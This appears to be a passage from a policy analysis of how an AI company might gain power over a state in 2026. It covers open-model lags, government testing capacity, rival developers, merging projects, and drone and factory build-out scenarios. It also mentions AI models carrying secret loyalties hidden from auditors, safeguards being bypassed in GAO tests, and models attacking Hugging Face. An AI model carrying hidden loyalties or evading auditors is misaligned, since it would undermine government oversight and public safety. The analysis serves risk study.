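Open models help attackers too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a newer version, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because criminals can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

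American officials might also hesitate to rely on a Chinese model in a national emergency, since it could contain hidden flaws even if they ran it on their own computers.

### How close is the field?

For about a year, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead had changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

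That count is by model, so it overstates how often companies overtake one another. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, two of the first four changes replaced one OpenAI model with another.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, by several months.

| Measurement | Period | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
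| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, stricter test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure relies on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, took the best open model on each day and found the latest date when the best closed model wasn't clearly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as caught up if it won at least 5% of the time. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

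The difference in scores also suggests a longer gap. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

It is less clear whether the gap in hacking is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, and the two organisations use different tests.

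With the AI of late 2026, a six-month delay probably wouldn't leave a government helpless. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse an attack by stronger models, although analysing an attack afterwards is easier than stopping one.

### What developers keep to themselves

These measurements cover only models with enough public test results. Edwards and Emberson point out that the measurements understate the gap whenever a leading developer has a better model it hasn't released. For example, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

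Suppose a company uses its best model privately for six months before release, and open models take another six months to catch up. A government relying on open models would be a year behind, or about 14 points on Epoch AI's index. That is nearly twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Rival companies also have private models, and the government could narrow the gap if they agreed to share them.

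### What the government has of its own

The US government has no frontier developer of its own, but it has experts and computers that it could use without a rival company's help.

| Resource | Possible use in a crisis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes | Examine the company's models and check claims by its rivals | Few staff, and access that depends on developers |
| National laboratories | Run models securely and judge the company's weapons research | Little experience of training frontier models |
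| Intelligence agencies | Discover the company's plans and its contacts abroad | Legal limits on spying on Americans |
| Early access to models | Prepare defences before a release | The company chooses what to hand over |
| Publicly owned compute | Run open or seized models without renting servers | Far smaller than the largest private sites |

The American testing institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in poor condition. It is part of the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's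 hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months, and the institute had no permanent leader in November.

In June, the administration also stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments. The centre still develops tests, including a set of 600 chemistry questions described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But it made that set with Scale AI, in which the AI developer Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. A government that wants independent evidence against one developer would need more testers that don't rely on another developer.

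Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer ties might bring the centre more money and attention, but they could also make it easier for a president to suppress a finding against a friendly company, whereas a published report would alert Congress and the courts.

Britain's AISI is better funded and has published detailed tests of American models. It could warn other governments about a company that Washington was protecting, but it has no police powers in the United States. It also relies on companies voluntarily giving it access to their models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until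 American officials had reviewed them. Anthropic had told AISI that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

America's arrangements for early access are voluntary too. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Inspectors would need to see a company's computers and records to find out whether it had held back its best model.

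The national laboratories could do more in an emergency. They have secure buildings, people with security clearances and experts on nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so at least one laboratory has worked with a frontier developer's weights.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,544 processors with 128 gigabytes of memory each. If one copy of a one-terabyte model needed ten processors, El Capitan could run more than 4,000 copies, which could search government software for flaws. But El Capitan draws about 30 MW, roughly 3% of the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site, so the government couldn't use it to keep up with a frontier developer in training new models. The government would also have to interrupt the machine's work on nuclear weapons.

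Intelligence agencies might recruit an employee or intercept a message to a foreign government, and so discover a plot that no model test would reveal. The National Security Agency generally needs a court order to target Americans, so the FBI would probably lead an investigation of American executives.

### Could the government count on the rivals?

Ajeya Cotra fears that if one developer pulled far ahead, its rivals' models might be too weak to help hold it back. A government could try to keep several companies similarly capable, but she notes in Planned Obsolescence that this is hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe.

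Rivals also depend on the same suppliers, such as Nvidia, and sometimes on each other. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also rents compute to it. If Google were the hostile company, it would control some of the computers that run Claude, which the government might need for its defence.

Rival developers' models can also have similar weaknesses. In spring 2026, Government Accountability Office investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. In less than 12 hours of testing per platform, they got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The results are a reason not to assume that a second supplier will be secure where the first one wasn't, though the tests were too few for reliable statistics and don't show that the four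 models share one technical flaw.

A rival might also side with the hostile company, perhaps for a share of power, or stay neutral until the winner was clear. The leading developers can coordinate. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and having the industry coordinate its pace. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". NDTV Profit reported that on 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

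These public statements favoured more oversight, and nothing about them suggests a plot. They had limits, since Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. But they show that competitors can agree on a position within days. An illegal alliance would be much harder to form, because each chief executive could betray the others to the government and take their customers.

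The more likely problem in late 2026 is that a rival would exploit a crisis. It could exaggerate the evidence against a competitor, or demand lasting access to government networks in return for defending them. In June the government acted against Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. Amazon's interests were mixed, because it makes its own models but also earns money from Anthropic, and there is no sign that it acted in bad faith. But officials had to judge evidence that one company supplied against another, and a strong testing institute would be most useful in such cases.

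### One project or several?

Instead of relying on rival developers to hold one company back, the government could merge frontier AI development into a single project under its control. It would then have the best models, the people who understand them and most of the compute, so an outside company would have almost no chance of matching it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with several separate ones. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies and might be easier to protect from theft. But it would be a more attractive target for spies, and China might speed up its work in response.

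The merger would remove the competitors with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. A secret loyalty would be easier to hide with fewer outside experts looking for it. The project's leaders could also keep the best models to themselves, because no competitor would push them to sell. They would work more closely with the government too, since a president could give a single project more time than each of five.

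More developers also means more leaders who might attempt a power grab. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are four developers, each with a 5% chance of attempting one, and that the other developers help keep each attempt's chance of success down to 10%. The chance of a successful power grab is then about 2%. A single project has only one group of leaders and a 5% chance of an attempt, so it is equally dangerous if that attempt has a 40% chance of success. Merging four developers therefore reduces the danger unless it makes an attempt roughly four times as likely to succeed.

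Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would be worse than several because it would concentrate too much power. It considers letting several companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. That would spread the benefits more widely, but every company would start from the same model and might inherit any secret loyalty in it. Checks on the project would also be policies that leaders could reverse once they were powerful enough, whereas separate companies have to compete to survive.

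The case for merging is stronger if one developer is already far ahead and the others can no longer check it. The government would then lose little protection by absorbing the others, and it might gain enough compute and expertise to catch up with the leader. While several developers are within months of one another, as they appear to be in late 2026, the government could get much of the same benefit by funding its own testers and computers and leaving the rivals independent.

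## How large a lead would a company need to overpower a state?

The leading AI developers are within months of one another in late 2026, and none is far enough ahead to defeat an army. But if AI began to improve several times faster than it does now, a lead of a few months could become a much larger gap in capability.

The largest possible lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom described in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has this advantage when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition.

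A company could take over one country with a smaller lead than it would need to take over the world. The size of the lead depends on the country, because an advantage is relative to the opponent. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of conquering the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

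A company could be strong enough to destroy a state and still be unable to rule it, which seizing power requires. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a fictional example in which robotics companies are at war with their governments. One company releases a deadly germ, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

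### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

Early discussions of decisive strategic advantage often imagined one project suddenly overtaking everyone else. If AI instead improves gradually at many companies, it is harder to see how one of them could get so far ahead. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded AI Futures Project, argued that it could still happen. He assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

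Kokotajlo reasoned that, since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should give the same advantage. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and they can keep their own discoveries secret while using everything others publish.

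Commenters questioned the historical comparison. Germany's army of 1939 might have beaten any army of 1910, but the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep it moving. An AI company with weapon designs decades ahead would also depend on ordinary suppliers. In Afghanistan, the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons over the Taliban and still couldn't keep them out of power.

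Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that a major country might pull ahead in AI but doubted that a company would. He argued that a company that kept its technology to itself would earn less than competitors that sold theirs, buy fewer chips and fall behind. This objection is weaker against today's developers, because they sell a model's answers while keeping its weights private.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret discoveries and its rivals make 100 a year, so they need a year to catch up. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 a year, they can catch up in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company would need 1,000 secrets. A long lead is therefore hard to keep while everyone is speeding up, especially for a company that gets most of its ideas from public research.

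He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the most important research when the acceleration began would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He expected it to gain control through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, not through war with the US government.

### How months become capability

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a three-month lead in methods reduces the computing needed by a factor of 3^0.25, or about 1.3.

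Suppose the leading company automates its AI research, making its progress ten times faster, and its closest rival does the same three months later. In those three months, the leader makes what would have been 2.5 years of progress at the old pace. Its lead is then a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16.

| Lead over the closest rival | Value at today's pace | Value if progress is 3 times faster | Value if progress is 10 times faster |
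|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 5.2 | 243 |

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, and they measure only efficiency. A company with a 16-fold lead needs a sixteenth of the computing power its rival needs to train an equally good model, but that doesn't make it 16 times better at fighting. The rival could make up the difference with 16 times as many chips, so a government could narrow the gap by giving the rival more computing power.

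According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, progress might also keep accelerating if doubling the research effort on AI algorithms at least doubled their quality. The same chips could then run twice as many AI researchers, who would make the next improvement sooner. Estimates from past research leave it uncertain whether quality would rise that much, but 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that it would.

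A small difference in that answer greatly changes how fast algorithms improve. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and each doubling of the total research done so far makes algorithms four times as efficient, the second doubling of efficiency takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. If each doubling of research made algorithms only 1.4 times as efficient, the second doubling of efficiency would take two years and the third four. These figures are also invented, and they ignore limits such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

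The evidence available in late 2026 doesn't show anything close to a tenfold speed-up. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that researchers at frontier developers have largely stopped writing their own code, but he has failed to automate his own job and thinks current systems aren't close to AGI. Writing code is only part of AI research. To make a project ten times faster, AI would have to cut 90% of its total duration, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

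Public measures of progress also suggest a smaller effect. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a fast but roughly steady pace since September 2024, though a speed-up that has just begun might not show in released models yet.

### From designs to weapons

Researchers disagree about how easily a lead in AI would become a lead in military force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect whoever first automates AI research to use it to design new weapons, then disable opponents' defences while suffering little harm. These weapons might include huge drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and missile defences that make nuclear weapons much less useful.

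Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that those who have superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" instead expect AI to take over much of people's work without giving anyone weapons that could defeat everyone else.

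Aschenbrenner was writing about superpowers, which already have arms factories, test ranges and armies. An AI company would have to build or acquire all of these.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Weapons development involves both kinds of work, and AI would speed up design more than testing. Suppose a new drone takes four years to design and one year to test. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the whole programme takes 1.4 years instead of five, so it is only 3.6 times faster. Neighbours might also notice the tests, especially if they involve explosives.

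Factories take longer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. An American car plant can be converted in six to ten months.

Robots to work in those factories are scarce too. The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even with the world's entire supply of the precision gears that robot joints need, manufacturers could make only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and a much stronger AI might run it better.

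Electricity supply could also limit the company. Binder estimates that after AGI arrived, the economy would need about four years to double its electricity generation and another two to double it again.

### Forethought's private army

Forethought describes a scenario in which a company gets past these obstacles. It automates its AI research, then replaces all its employees. It develops years' worth of new technology in months, raises trillions of dollars, and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up this monopoly, the chief executive orders his robots to make an army of tiny drones that "neutralise" key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

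Most of this path, which Forethought calls a "secret build-out", happens in the open. The government knows about the factories and is trying to break up the company that owns them. Only the order to make weapons has to be secret, and it comes near the end. The company therefore has to look like an ordinary, though enormous, manufacturer until it can produce weapons faster than the government can respond.

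There is some precedent for converting civilian factories quickly. During the Second World War, American car factories switched to military vehicles. Fighter plane production had been growing 1.25-fold a year, and it grew 2.8-fold when wartime demand surged, according to Denain and Rivière. But the government was directing that effort, not trying to stop it. Even with government money, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

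General-purpose robots might switch much faster to making weapons, since some would need only new instructions. The company would still need explosives or other weapons to put on the drones. American manufacturers and buyers of explosives need federal licences or permits, so the company would have to either explain why it was stocking up in advance or lose time by waiting.

The final step, from killing officials to governing, is also doubtful. The American line of succession has 18 people after the president, and commanders outside Washington would still have troops. The company's chief executive would have to prevent all of them from organising a response, then get the rest of the country to obey him. If robots replaced the soldiers and officials who normally enforce a ruler's orders, he would need enough robots to control the whole country.

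### How fast could factories and robots multiply?

A company could build such a force much faster if robots made factories that made more robots. Growth would then no longer depend on the number of human workers. Researchers call the resulting surge in production an industrial explosion.

Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He found that, with the production methods of 2017, it could double its output about once a year, or in less than two years allowing for construction delays. Forethought also estimates that factories, machines and other physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI.

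Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. His estimates assume no new technology, so he thinks the eventual pace could be faster.

To grow from 10,000 drones to 1 million, a hundredfold increase, a company needs about 6.6 doublings. The time this takes therefore depends on the doubling time.

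| Assumed doubling time | Where the assumption comes from | Time to reach 1 million drones |
|---|---|---|
| 33 months | Recent growth in world drone production | 18 years |
| 10 to 16 months | Denain and Rivière's estimate for drones after a surge in demand | 5.5 to 9 years |
| 12 months | Binder's and Forethought's estimates for an automated economy | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | A much faster rate that Forethought considers | 6.6 months |

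These growth rates describe whole industries, and one company could grow faster by taking factories and parts from others. It could also buy drones. The world made about 16 million in 2025, so a million is about three weeks' production. But an order for a million would be hard to hide, and the company would still have to arm the drones.

Large numbers of drones don't guarantee victory. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, production of small attack drones grew to more than two million a year, yet neither side won quickly.

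### Could one company outgrow everyone?

Forethought also considers whether a company could become larger than the rest of the world's economy. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more than half of the world's physical capital. It couldn't buy that much, because the total is worth about $400 trillion. But if it acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

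Forethought considers this plausible but unlikely, and would bet against monthly doublings immediately after AGI. It later added that monthly doublings seem more plausible once AI has improved its own software far beyond AGI. At one doubling a year, growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion would take nearly nine years.

A company that wanted to dominate only the United States would need less capital. If a quarter of the world's physical capital is there, the company would have to grow its own from $1 trillion to $100 trillion. That is another hundredfold increase, which would take 6.6 years at one doubling a year.

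Other companies could use those years to copy its technology. Forethought thinks copying is the main reason a leading country might fail to outgrow the rest of the world, but it expects a company to keep secrets better than a country because a company is easier to coordinate. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that a company run by AI would have no human employees left to leak its secrets or spy for its rivals.

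Rivals might also catch up in AI without catching up economically. *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes the two because the first company to use a powerful model might gain factories, customers and money that a latecomer wouldn't get from an equally good model.

The LessWrong commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or severely restricted its trade. A company would be in a worse position, because its own government could attack it, restrict its trade, or send the police.

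### What would the state see?

Rapid growth of this kind would appear in records that governments already keep. The company would need land, building permits, grid connections and imported machinery, and it would have to pay tax or explain why it didn't. Satellites could photograph the factories. But officials might welcome the investment, and they would find it much harder to judge what the factories were for than to detect them, since robots that can build houses may also be able to build weapons.

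The state's response time matters most when the company's drone fleet is growing fast. Suppose officials discover that a company has 100,000 armed drones and take two months to act. If the fleet doubles every year, it will have about 112,000 drones by then. If it doubles every month, it will have 400,000. At that rate, the company would make half of its first million drones in the final month, so a state that waited for certainty could act too late.

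But the state could cut power to the factories, arrest the managers or bomb the buildings before the drones were ready, so it wouldn't have to match the company's production. Forethought recommends that governments closely supervise AI-enabled weapons research, which would give officials a reason to inspect such a company before it had an army. A company that relied on deception would have to deceive those inspectors too.

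### Money and arms

In late 2026 no frontier developer can come close to matching the American military. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion is about 8% of that, and close to Britain's defence spending. But the company owes most of its revenue to suppliers within a year, so it could spend little of it on weapons.

The American military has about 1.3 million active personnel and equipment accumulated over decades. An AI company couldn't catch up even if investors gave it as much money as the US spends on defence in a year, and the government could stop arms manufacturers from selling to it.

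Budgets would be a poor guide to military strength if robots could make weapons from raw materials with almost no human labour. Binder similarly measures the automated economy in physical output because prices would change so much. It would then be fairer to compare how many useful weapons each side could make and how soon.

### Would nuclear weapons help?

Nuclear weapons give a government less protection from a company at home than from a foreign enemy. If the president threatened a nuclear strike on a data centre in Indiana, the company's executives might not believe him, because the strike would kill Americans. He also wouldn't need a nuclear weapon, because ordinary bombs can destroy a data centre. If the company's robots had already entered Washington, a nuclear attack on them would destroy the city the president was trying to save.

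Nuclear weapons could still make a power grab harder. They would discourage a foreign government from sending troops to help the company. Some American missile submarines are always hidden at sea, and their crews might reject orders from the company's chief executive if he seized the White House. Other nuclear powers might also attack rather than let him take control of the American arsenal.

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would give a country a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues. To gain that advantage, the country would have to find nearly every enemy submarine or stop nearly every missile. A company might need a smaller lead to overthrow its own government, because that government would be reluctant to use nuclear weapons at home. But the company might then need the larger lead to protect itself from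 foreign governments.

### Which leads would be enough?

No one has established how many months ahead a company would need to be. That depends on how fast AI research and manufacturing are advancing, and on how much of the state's force the company can already influence.

| The company's lead | Other assumptions | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Three months at today's pace | Rivals have similar models, and people run the army | No |
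| Three months, with research ten times faster | The company has no factories, and people still run the army | Probably not by force, though it might help the company win over the government |
| Two years in an automated economy that doubles every year | The company and the state's other suppliers start with equal production | Perhaps not. The company would make four times as much, but the state would still have its existing weapons |
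| Seven months, with factories that double every month | The company starts with 10,000 armed drones, and nobody interrupts production | Possibly, if a million drones could defeat the army and control the country |
| Long enough to hide a secret loyalty from every auditor | The army relies on machines that run the company's models | Possibly, even without factories of its own |

The last case could require the shortest lead, because the company would only have to stay ahead of the auditors until the state had built an army for it. A company starting from nothing would need a lead long enough to design weapons, build factories and produce a large force, and the state would have all that time to stop it.
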